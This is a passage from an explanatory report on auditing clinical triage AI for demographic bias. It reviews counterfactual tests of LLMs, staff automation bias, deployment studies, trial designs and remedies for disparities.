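A difference in risk between two patients justifies different labels only if the threshold for action falls between their risks. Suppose the tool should flag every patient whose risk is above 5%. If a man with certain symptoms has a 15% risk of a heart attack and a woman with the same symptoms has an 8% risk, the tool should flag both. If the risks were 7% and 3%, it could reasonably flag only the man. Even then, the auditor should check where the 3% came from, because if doctors often miss heart attacks in women, their records will understate women's risk.

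For each detail, clinicians can therefore write down in advance which version, if either, should be more urgent. The auditor then looks for flips that go the wrong way or have no medical reason. For example, DeepSeek's ratio for abdominal pain was 2.41, meaning that it more often rated the woman's version as less urgent, although a possible pregnancy would justify rating it as more urgent.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 352 children's emergency records. They added one line to a record, such as the child's insurance or housing, and checked whether the ESI level changed. They separated details that should not affect triage, such as race, from those that sometimes should, such as an ambulance crew's advance warning or concerns about safety at home. An injured child with an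 unsafe home, for example, may well need to be seen sooner.

### Reactions to any added detail

Aljohani and colleagues first ran the same records through ten models five times each. Seven models gave identical answers every time, so randomness cannot explain why their answers changed when the researchers added a line. MedGemma-4B-PT, a small medical model, gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of the records, and they excluded it.

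The cause could still be the presence of an extra line rather than its content. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model that the researchers had told to ignore such details:

| Line added to the record | Rated less urgent than the original | Rated more urgent than the original |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race: White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Race: Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Language: English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
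| Language: needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding "Black" changed 19% of the ratings and adding "White" changed 16%, with almost the same net movement for both. The ratings apparently depended more on whether race was mentioned than on which race it was.

For housing, by contrast, the groups differ in a way that the totals don't show. The lines about stable and unstable housing each changed about 18% of the ratings, but when they did, stable housing nearly always lowered the urgency and unstable housing usually raised it.

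Medical training and larger size did not make models more consistent. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT changed 72% of its ratings after a line about race or language was added, and most of those changes were by more than one ESI level. The most stable model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned on nurses' triage levels. It changed only 5.3% of its ratings across all the added lines.

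A model could achieve such a low figure by ignoring everything at the end of a record. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this by adding serious symptoms. The fine-tuned model raised the urgency of every record when the added line described an active seizure, and of 93% when it described severe breathing difficulty. But it also rated 10.5% of the children as less urgent than before when the researchers added an irrelevant detail, that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend.

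The fine-tuned model was also stable on 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, which the researchers present as an external test. But its training data included 245 cases of the same kind. If these are the same cases, the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new ones.

### More urgent ratings for patients labeled Black

In a 2025 Nature Medicine paper, Omar and colleagues reported one of the largest tests of race and other social characteristics. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+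 groups as for others, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

The effect on triage may be much smaller than these headline figures suggest. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), asked nine models whether each of 500 cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was urgent. Triage differed significantly between groups in only two models. With all models combined, the urgency score rose by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients. By comparison, GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for one with no such description. The researchers analysed the groups' cases as unrelated rather than as matched pairs, which could have hidden small but consistent effects.

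In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked whether a team of models would average out such effects. They used 120 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess and five model families. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which answered independently and then exchanged answers for two rounds. A final call to the model combined their decisions. The researchers tried four communication patterns, ranging from every copy seeing all the others' answers to a chain in which each copy saw only the previous one's.

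Working alone, the models gave the Black and White versions different triage levels in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons. Some of these differences were random, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, but the direction was clear. Llama, for example, rated the Black version as more urgent 99 times and the White version 11 times.

The teams' ratings still differed by race. In all 20 combinations of model and communication pattern, the average final rating was more urgent for the Black version than for the White version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of an ESI level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 by one level. Hispanic and Asian versions were also rated more urgent than White versions in nearly every combination.

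The 20 results share the same 120 cases, and each model appears four times, so they are not independent. The claim that every model has a communication pattern that amplifies the gap is also weaker than it sounds. For one Qwen3 team, "amplification" means a change from 0.044 to 0.047, and for one Phi-4 team the gap stayed at 0.025. Differences that small could easily come from random variation between runs. The consistent direction is much better established than the differences between teams.

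Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. The researchers repeated part of the experiment and asked two of the models to explain each decision. The final triage levels differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 paired runs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race. An auditor has to compare the decisions for the two versions directly. For a team of models, the auditor has to compare both the team's final decisions and each member's.

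#### A consumer tool with no significant difference

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, found no significant effect of patient race or gender on the triage recommendations of ChatGPT's consumer health service. The test used 16 versions of each of 60 case descriptions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* explains that three physicians set the correct urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

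The test was too small to show that the tool treats patients equally. Among cases that clearly needed a doctor within two days or an emergency department, the tool undertriaged 19 of 112 versions describing Black patients (17.0%) and 16 of 112 describing White patients (14.3%). After allowing for differences between cases, the odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 7.53. The data are therefore compatible with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of undertriage that White patients have. The counts for women and men happened to be the same as those for Black and White patients, so the result for gender is just as uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, which Medical Brief reproduces, the intervals did not exclude clinically meaningful differences.

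The choice of cases limited the test further. Of the 35 undertriaged answers, 33 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). In the asthma scenario, the tool undertriaged 28 of 32 versions, which left little room for race or gender to change the answer. A better test would include many cases near the border between two triage levels. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the test could not separate the effect of describing a patient as Black from the effect of mentioning race at all.

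The design could detect large effects. Where either of two adjacent levels was acceptable, the answer changed in 13.3% of cases with an added remark playing down the symptoms, as a relative might, and in 3.3% without it.

### Why hospital records point the other way

Nurses in California hospitals undertriaged Black patients more often than White patients, yet in several of these experiments, models rated patients labeled Black as more urgent. Both findings can be correct, because a counterfactual test measures only how a model reacts to the label, while hospital records reflect the whole visit. A nurse may have asked fewer questions, overlooked paleness on darker skin or written a shorter note. The test cannot detect those earlier differences because both versions of a counterfactual pair contain the same note.

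Suppose the notes about Black patients leave out enough that a model rates those patients, on average, 0.10 of an ESI level less urgent than they are, while the word "Black" makes the rating 0.05 of a level more urgent. The counterfactual test would show a bias in favor of Black patients, although the tool would still underrate their urgency by 0.05 of a level. If the hospital's notes did not state race, that bias would disappear, but the missing information would remain.

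Nurses and models may also react differently to race itself. In the experiment with filmed cases, nurses tended to undertriage Black and Hispanic actors more often, although the estimates were imprecise. A general-purpose LLM learns from a much wider range of text than past triage decisions, including medical writing about diseases that are more common among Black people. Its developers may also have trained it to avoid dismissing patients from disadvantaged groups. The experiments did not test these possibilities, and Wang and colleagues found only weak evidence that medical writing had an influence. Mistral cited race as a risk factor in eight of its explanations, but none of these came from a run in which the triage decision differed.

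Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent ratings for Black patients are still a harm, because emergency departments have limited capacity and unnecessary tests carry risks. But in their own results, the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital's nurses had, and for four of the five models, the ratings of the Black versions were slightly closer to the nurses' levels. If the nurses' levels were right, the more urgent answer was often the better one, and the error was in the rating of the White version. An auditor needs a reference standard to know which rating was wrong, because the direction of a flip shows only which version the tool rated as more urgent.

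### Equal answers that are equally wrong

A counterfactual test can miss errors that affect all groups about equally, as the asthma scenario in the ChatGPT Health test shows. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four uses of a rescue inhaler, and in one version the measurements suggested that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. The tool usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Its reason, that the patient could still speak in full sentences, was much the same for Black and White patients and for women and men. A low flip rate in this scenario would show only that the tool put patients in each group in about the same danger.

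Gemini-3-Flash had a similar problem in the experiment by Young and Matthews. Its rating changed in just 0.5% of pairs once the researchers had removed the name, age and gender, but it matched the nurse's rating in only 43% of cases. In the main experiment, it gave a level 2 rating to 78% of the patients whom nurses had placed at level 1.

Fine-tuning can produce the same kind of consistency. Adding lines about race or language hardly changed the answers of the model that Aljohani and colleagues trained on nurses' decisions, but the model could still have learned from the nurses to underrate children whose notes are brief. Adding "needs an interpreter" to a detailed note would not reveal that error.

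An auditor should therefore use cases that already have a reference standard and count the pairs in which the tool is wrong for both versions. Suppose one tool never flips on 200 urgent pairs but misses both versions in 60 of them, while a second tool flips on 12 pairs and misses both versions in 10. The first tool has the lower flip rate, but it misses 60 patients in each version, and the second misses at most 22. The second tool's 12 flips still need investigation, but choosing the first tool to avoid them would leave many more urgent patients waiting.

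## Testing the tool with the staff who will use it

The tests so far measure the tool's own answers. In many clinics, a nurse sees the label and then decides, so some of the tool's mistakes never affect patients. The nurse's review reduces inequality only if nurses catch the tool's mistakes in every group.

Suppose a tool misses 10% of urgent cases in group A and 20% in group B. Staff notice and correct half of the misses in group A but only 30% of those in group B, so the final miss rates are 5% and 14%. The gap has narrowed from 10 percentage points to 9, but urgent cases in group B are now 2.8 times as likely to be missed as those in group A, up from twice as likely.

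Staff can also add mistakes by overruling correct labels. Suppose they downgrade 2% of the urgent patients whom the tool correctly flagged in group A and 8% in group B:

| Per 1,000 urgent patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool's misses | 100 | 200 |
| Misses that staff correct | 50 | 60 |
| Tool's correct flags | 900 | 800 |
| Correct flags that staff overrule | 18 | 64 |
| Final misses | 68 | 204 |

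Staff review now makes group B slightly worse off than if staff had always followed the tool. If *m* is the tool's miss rate, *r* the share of misses that staff correct and *d* the share of correct flags that they overrule, the final miss rate is *m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*d*. An auditor needs to know *m*, *r* and *d* for each group.

### How a label changes a nurse's decision

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation with too little checking. In an inbox, it is most dangerous when the tool labels a message "routine", because the nurse has a reason not to look closely. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment on prescribing antidepressants in which wrong recommendations made clinicians less accurate than they were without advice. If a tool's errors are concentrated in one group, staff who follow its recommendations will repeatedly make mistakes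 with patients in that group.

People also tend to fix on the first suggestion they see. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* cites research in which health professionals would start from the software's diagnosis and "work backward" to check whether the other information fit. Suppose a patient writes, "I need more of my inhaler, I've used it every hour since last night." A nurse who first sees the label "refill request" may overlook the asthma attack. A vague message contains less to contradict a wrong label, so staff will probably correct fewer mistakes in groups that send vague messages more often.

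Staff decide when to overrule a label, and they may do so more readily for some patients than for others. In the Boston emergency department with two kinds of alert, the gap between Black and White patients was wider for the alert that depended on staff's own concern. Nurses might show a similar difference when deciding whether to overrule a "non-urgent" label.

Frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore flags, which can cause unequal errors even if the tool has the same error rates in two patient groups. When urgent cases are rarer in one group, a larger share of that group's flags are false, so staff may take them less seriously and miss more of the group's real emergencies.

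The timing and wording of the advice may matter too. At UMass Memorial in Massachusetts, software called KATE alerts nurses when a different triage level may be more appropriate, according to *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* in Becker's Hospital Review. Other tools display a recommended level for every patient. A recommendation shown before the nurse has chosen a level can influence that first choice, while a later alert can only change it. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Triage in Primary Care* that poorly designed explanations can make users more likely to rely too heavily on the advice. An auditor should therefore test the exact screen that staff will use.

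### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether biased advice could make otherwise fair decisions unequal. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Caucasian or African American and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

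One group of participants decided without advice. The other four groups received advice from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African American and Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help." Others saw only whether the model had flagged a risk of violence.

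These are the odds ratios for clinicians calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 means that they called the police more often for the first group named, or when the model advised it:

| Advice | African American vs. Caucasian | Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | Model advised police vs. did not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Unbiased order | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
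| Biased order | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians who decided alone showed no clear bias, but those who received biased instructions called the police more often for African American and Muslim men. The ratios were similar for participants without clinical training (1.55 and 1.72), so clinical training did little to prevent this bias.

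The researchers conclude that flags allowed people to keep making unbiased decisions. The last column supports part of this conclusion, because clinicians followed the biased orders but not the biased flags. The evidence on race is weaker, because the ratios of 1.54 for biased orders and 1.12 for biased flags have such wide intervals that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians also appeared to follow the unbiased model less closely when it used flags (1.57) than when it gave orders (2.74). A hospital that replaces "send to the emergency department" with "possible cardiac symptoms" might therefore reduce the harm from wrong labels but lose some of the benefit of correct ones. The experiment measured how often people called the police but not whether they were right to, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

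The researchers excluded anyone who finished in less than five minutes, but staff sorting an inbox may spend only seconds on a message. They also stated the man's race openly, which may have made participants more careful to treat everyone alike. Careful wording cannot help if the software moves messages down the queue before anyone reads them.

### Physicians with GPT-4 and a patient with chest pain

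In the 2022 experiment, the advice was biased. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, studied how physicians respond to the same advice about different patients. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to see a White man and 25 a Black woman, both reading the same script.

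The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After answering each question, they could change their answer with help from GPT-4, then a leading model. They all read the same prepared response for the first two questions and could ask the model whatever they liked for the last two.

| | White man | Black woman |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct before advice | 47% | 63% |
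| Correct after advice | 65% | 80% |
| Improvement, in percentage points | 18 | 18 |

The physicians were willing to change their minds, and their scores rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the gap in favor of the Black woman hardly changed. Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias.

However, the trial compared two patients, and all the physicians received help from GPT-4, so reconsidering the question could explain some of the improvement. The patients differed in both race and sex, which could have had opposite effects. The trial also had one case and 25 physicians per group, so it could not rule out a modest difference in how much the advice helped each patient.

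The results might have been very different if the advice had been wrong. At first, only 12% of physicians chose the correct triage answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two to three days. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, a newer version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have agreed with the most common wrong answer. A hospital therefore cannot assume that results from one model version will hold after an update.

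An audit cannot assume that an accurate model will make staff accurate. Goh and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which LLM assistance did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the LLM did better on its own. In another study, on treatment decisions, assistance improved physicians' performance, but they still did no better than the LLM alone.

### A staff test with planted mistakes

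Before launch, a hospital can measure how well its own staff catch wrong labels by planting some in a simulated inbox. The auditor starts with old messages whose urgency reviewers have already established, and randomly assigns each nurse to see a given message with the correct label, a wrong label or no label. Each nurse sees each message only once. Suppose the results for urgent messages are:

| Share of urgent messages that nurses recognize | Group A | Group B |
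|---|---:|---:|
| With no label | 88% | 84% |
| With a wrong "routine" label | 70% | 48% |

The wrong label lowers recognition by 18 percentage points in group A and 36 in group B. Without labels, nurses do almost equally well for both groups, so testing either the nurses or the tool alone would not reveal this problem.

The auditor can test whether the patient's identity causes the gap by showing different nurses the same message with different patient names. If the gap disappears, the content or style of group B's messages is the more likely cause.

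The simulation should resemble a normal shift, with nurses working at their usual speed and with the usual interruptions. The share of urgent messages should also be realistic, because nurses will check more carefully if half of the messages are urgent than if 1 or 2 in 100 are. In the first example, staff corrected 50% of the tool's misses in one group and 30% in the other. To detect a difference of that size with 80% power, the auditor needs about 90 misses per group, or more if the same nurses or messages appear repeatedly, because those results are not independent.

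Even a realistic simulation leaves out much of the job. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a study based on observations and interviews at three Danish emergency departments, describes triage as a changing process of negotiation rather than a single act of classification. A nurse may ask a colleague, look at the patient again or change the priority when a bed becomes free. Only a test in the real department can include these safeguards and show whether some patients benefit from them more than others.

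### Emergency triage at three hospitals

In the best-known test in real departments, R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied nurses using a triage tool called TriageGO in three emergency departments in the northeastern United States. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic analysis of the same deployment by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes the tool. TriageGO displays a recommended triage level with a short explanation, and nurses can choose another level. The Johns Hopkins study of incomplete problem lists also featured this tool.

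The tool is a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, not an LLM. It uses age, sex, vital signs, how the patient arrived, the main complaint and current medical problems. It does not read the nurse's free-text note. The deployment is therefore useful evidence about how nurses work with automated advice, but it cannot show how often a classifier misreads notes about different groups of patients.

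The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

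After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the shorter stay to the tool. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news account of the original study, reports that nurses also identified more of the patients who later died in the hospital or needed intensive care. If so, they did this while rating a smaller share of all patients as urgent.

But the kinds of patients may have changed as well. Going by the percentages, the number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, at about 22,700 in each period, while the number at levels 4 and 5 rose by more than 12,000. At the first department, the "before" period was during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people with minor problems stayed away from hospitals. If such patients later returned, the share of less urgent ratings would have risen even without the tool.

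Nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse. This does not prove that agreeing more would help, because, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, the nurses who often agreed may have been more skilled and known when to disagree. For an audit, the useful comparison is how often nurses were right to disagree with the tool in each patient group, which overall agreement rates cannot show.

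#### Results by race

According to the news account, more older patients received urgent levels with the tool, and more younger patients received less urgent ones. This might reflect better triage, because older patients are more often seriously ill, but it does not show whether errors fell in either age group.

*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) is a three-page report on how the deployment affected equity. According to a secondhand account from the certification company AI CERTs, *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients. The account gives neither the starting sensitivities nor any uncertainty intervals.

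Such a difference can be uncertain even in a large study. Suppose each period included 500 severely ill Black patients and 1,000 severely ill White patients, and nurses identified about 65% of them. The difference between the two improvements is 5.3 percentage points, and its 95% interval would run from about −2 to 13 points. The improvement for Black patients would be unlikely to be due to chance, but there would be only weak evidence that they benefited more than White patients.

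The results also depend on which patients were counted as "severe" cases. If the tool changed decisions about intensive care, it would have changed part of the standard used to judge it. Three of the seven authors list the company Beckman Coulter Diagnostics as an affiliation, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

### Projected benefits in a 2026 meta-analysis

The results from these three hospitals also influenced the equity estimates in a much larger review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), which covered 27 studies of digital triage. It pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients and found an average area under the curve of 0.874 (95% interval 0.845 to 0.898). This figure describes the models' scores, not what nurses do after seeing them.

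Ashour and colleagues then estimated the effects of AI-assisted triage on 10,000 emergency visits. Under their assumptions, it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and produce 45 to 120 more false alarms. They also projected fewer misses among some racial and ethnic minority groups and patients with limited English.

The researchers calculated these equity benefits rather than observing them, multiplying reported changes in sensitivity by an assumed number of critically ill patients. For example, if 2.5% of patients are critically ill, 10,000 visits include 250 of them. A 7.7-point rise in sensitivity would then mean about 19 fewer missed patients, and a 2.4-point rise about 6 fewer. The calculation makes the result easier to picture but adds no evidence that the tool caused the rise or that the same rise would occur at another hospital.

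The projections relied largely on a small amount of group data, including the report by Hinson and colleagues. Ashour and colleagues rated that study at serious risk of bias because it compared periods before and after the launch without a control group. They call their projections exploratory and warn against treating them as observed reductions in inequity. A hospital should not cite the projections as proof that a triage tool will help underserved patients.

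### When patients use the tool directly

Some tools advise patients before any staff are involved, so the test includes how patients react. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four prospective studies of such tools with real primary care patients. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees. None of the studies compared triage accuracy between demographic groups, although three recorded patients' age and sex.

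Patients do not always follow the advice. In one of the studies, 53% of the patients whom a COVID-19 tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or gone elsewhere, and others may have lacked transport, childcare or the money for a visit. If these obstacles are more common in one group, equally accurate advice will still lead to unequal care.

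An audit can also measure access to care. In England, people can refer themselves to NHS talking therapies through a chatbot from the company Limbic, and its use has been associated with more referrals from minority groups. That is encouraging if people who needed help had previously found the usual route too difficult. But referral counts don't measure whether the chatbot assesses people's needs correctly. To check that, an audit would have to follow people after referral and compare their assessed urgency, waiting times and treatment by group.

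### Silent running, before-and-after studies and randomized rollout

These studies answer different questions partly because of their designs. A hospital can use three main designs to test a tool on current patients:

| Design | What staff see | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | No labels | The tool's errors and the staff's errors, separately | Cannot show how staff react to labels |
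| Before-and-after study | Labels from the launch date | Errors of staff and tool together | Other changes may explain the result |
| Randomized rollout | Labels at randomly chosen clinics or times | The effect of giving staff the tool | Needs many urgent cases in every group |

In silent running, the tool labels real cases as they arrive, but staff do not see the labels. This allows comparisons like the one in a Mount Sinai study. For two months, more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals predicted which patients would need admission, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's in nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The nurses identified 64.8% of admissions and the model 70.8%, epocrates reports. Statistically combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve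 the result, but a nurse who sees the model's answer might do better or worse.

Silent running also provides a baseline for measuring automation bias. Suppose that while the tool's labels are hidden, staff recognize 60% of the urgent cases it misses, but after launch they recognize only 40%. If nothing else has changed, the labels have made staff less likely to notice these patients. The auditor can make the same comparison for each patient group. The hospital needs to decide in advance who will act if the hidden labels reveal an emergency that staff have overlooked.

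A before-and-after study includes the staff's reactions, but its results can also change because of new staff, a different mix of patients or a new team to handle messages. These changes are easily mistaken for an effect of the tool, so a comparison site helps. If a group's miss rate falls from 20% to 14% at a hospital with the tool and from 20% to 17% at a similar hospital without it, the best estimate of the tool's effect is 3 percentage points, not 6. When several sites adopt a tool at different times, those still waiting can serve as the comparison.

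In a randomized rollout, chance decides which clinics, shifts or weeks use the tool, so those with and without it are similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Randomizing individual messages in the same inbox is less reliable because moving one message up the queue delays the others. The unlabeled messages would wait longer than they would in a clinic without the tool, which would make the tool appear more helpful than it is. Nurses might also start to treat unlabeled messages as unimportant. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues note that studies in general practice have almost never randomized whole clinics.

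A study described as randomized can still be unreliable. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, another widely used scale. The odds of death in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% interval 0.32 to 0.47). An interval that narrow requires many deaths. If the ratio comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, roughly 6% of the Manchester group must have died in the department. That would be extraordinarily high for a general emergency department, so other researchers should check the data before anyone relies on the result.

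In *Applying Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool (START) to improve patient flow*, Berendsen Russell, Seimon and colleagues (2024) call their study of two Australian emergency departments "randomised", but they used a convenience sample, meaning patients who were easy to include, and included only admitted patients. Researchers can use such a study to compare how quickly admitted patients move through the department, but not to count false alarms among patients who went home.

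Testing whether a tool changes the gap between groups takes far more cases than testing whether it helps overall. Suppose staff without the tool miss 15% of urgent cases in group A and 25% in group B, and staff with the tool miss 10% in both. The trial needs about 390 urgent cases in each of the four combinations of group and tool use to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point reduction in the gap. If 1.4% of messages are urgent, each combination needs about 28,000 messages. Randomizing whole clinics may raise the number further, because cases from the same clinic tend to have similar results.

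Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, but several hospitals planning to introduce the same tool could randomize the order in which their clinics receive it and combine the results. Reviewers should not know which clinics were using the tool, and the messages they review should include some that neither the tool nor the staff marked as urgent.

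## Reducing a disparity once it is found

The right remedy for a gap between groups depends on what caused it. For example, training a classifier on more Spanish messages will not help if the translation software drops a symptom before the classifier reads it. This table matches common causes with remedies:

| Cause | Remedy and what it changes | What it can make worse | How to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
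| Labels contain staff's past mistakes | Clinicians relabel cases, which changes the answers the model learns | Reviewers may add biases of their own | Score the old and new models against fresh, blinded labels |
| Too few examples from one group | Collect more, which changes the wording the model has seen | Scores become too high if most of the added cases are urgent | Check misses and calibration on an ordinary sample |
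| Judgmental or irrelevant text | Rewrite or remove it, which changes the input | Symptoms may disappear with it | Have clinicians compare the facts, then run both versions |
| An LLM reacts to the patient's description | Change the prompt, which changes how the model uses the input | Accuracy and consistency | Repeat the counterfactual test, including runs on identical text |
| Scores understate one group's risk | Recalibrate, which changes what a score means | Corrections for small groups are unstable | Check calibration on later patients |
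| Many urgent cases score just below the threshold | Lower it, which changes who is flagged | False alarms | Count misses and false alarms in each group |
| The text does not settle how urgent a case is | Send it to a clinician, which changes who decides | Workload and delays | Compare final decisions between groups |

The retest needs cases that were not used to choose the remedy. If a hospital tries ten remedies on the same 40 urgent messages and keeps the best, the gap in errors between patient groups will probably look smaller by chance alone.

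### Better labels and more examples

Few hospitals can relabel tens of thousands of messages. Clinicians can start with cases where the model and the label disagree, because many of those labels may be wrong, as they were in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*. But this misses any mistake the model has learned from the labels, because the model and the label then agree, so clinicians should also review a random sample of cases from every group that both call non-urgent.

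Collecting more examples of a group helps only if the model has seen too few. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) describe a gap with a different cause. They trained models on notes from Cincinnati Children's Hospital to predict which children would receive an anxiety diagnosis, with a separate model for each of five ages. On average, the rate of missed diagnoses was 9 percentage points higher for girls than for boys. At age 15, the model missed 55% of the girls with anxiety and 42% of the boys with anxiety, even though girls made up 69% of the training patients. Adding more girls' notes would probably not have closed that gap.

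Extra examples can also distort the scores. If developers raise the share of urgent messages in the training data from 1.4% to 50%, a score of 0.5 will correspond to a risk of about 1.4% in the real inbox. They can correct this by converting each score to odds and multiplying by 0.014/0.986. If they add urgent messages from only one group and skip the correction, that group's scores may rise more than the others'. The tool will then catch more of the group's urgent messages, but partly because it flags more of the group's messages overall, including those that aren't urgent.

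Adding examples to an LLM's prompt can also backfire, as it did on the Medicaid patients' messages that Basu and colleagues tested.

### Removing or rewriting text

Ive and colleagues suspected that the notes caused the gap. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average, and more of them came from specialist departments such as neurology. The researchers scored sentences higher for containing words that were frequent in one child's notes but rare in others'. They removed the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences from the training notes and retrained the models. Separately, they replaced names with labels such as "person1" and changed "he" and "she" to "they".

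Removing the low-scoring sentences narrowed the gap in missed cases by 27% on average. Neutral names and pronouns alone slightly widened it. The average hides large differences between ages:

| Age | Boys missed, before and after | Girls missed, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 24%, 34% | 37%, 36% | 13, 2 |
| 8 | 58%, 42% | 62%, 42% | 4, 0 |
| 10 | 28%, 27% | 36%, 41% | 8, 14 |
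| 12 | 28%, 39% | 36%, 48% | 8, 9 |
| 15 | 42%, 36% | 55%, 43% | 13, 7 |

At age 5, the gap closed almost entirely because the model missed more boys. At ages 8 and 15, it missed fewer children of both sexes but raised many more false alarms. Among 8-year-old boys without anxiety, for example, the false positive rate rose from 14% to 44%. At ages 10 and 12, the gap grew.

Some of these changes may have come from retraining rather than from the choice of sentences. When the researchers removed sentences at random as a comparison, the miss rate among 12-year-old girls rose from 36% to 53%. The models were also weak, averaging 61% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%. The study is stronger evidence that editing notes can change which patients a classifier misses than that this method makes it fairer.

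Huang and colleagues tried rewriting as a remedy for judgmental wording. For each of the four medical conditions they studied, they took the LLM whose treatment choices had shifted most and told it to rewrite the note neutrally, keeping all the objective information. The model then chose a treatment based on the rewritten note. This worked less well than letting the model reason for longer.

The researchers conclude that LLMs have difficulty recognizing stigmatizing language even though it influences them. That may be true, but even a faithful rewrite would keep some of the facts that contribute to the shift, such as a patient running out of oxycodone early. The researchers did not test a separate model for the rewriting because they considered this impractical in a hospital. A hospital that can run two models could test it, with clinicians checking that the rewrite omits no symptoms.

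### Fairness instructions and step-by-step prompts

Changing a prompt takes little effort, so it is often the first remedy people try. Young and Matthews tested two prompt changes on their pairs of emergency cases. In the first, they instructed the model to use only clinical severity and not let demographics influence its judgment. In the second, they instructed it to work through the complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources before choosing a triage level.

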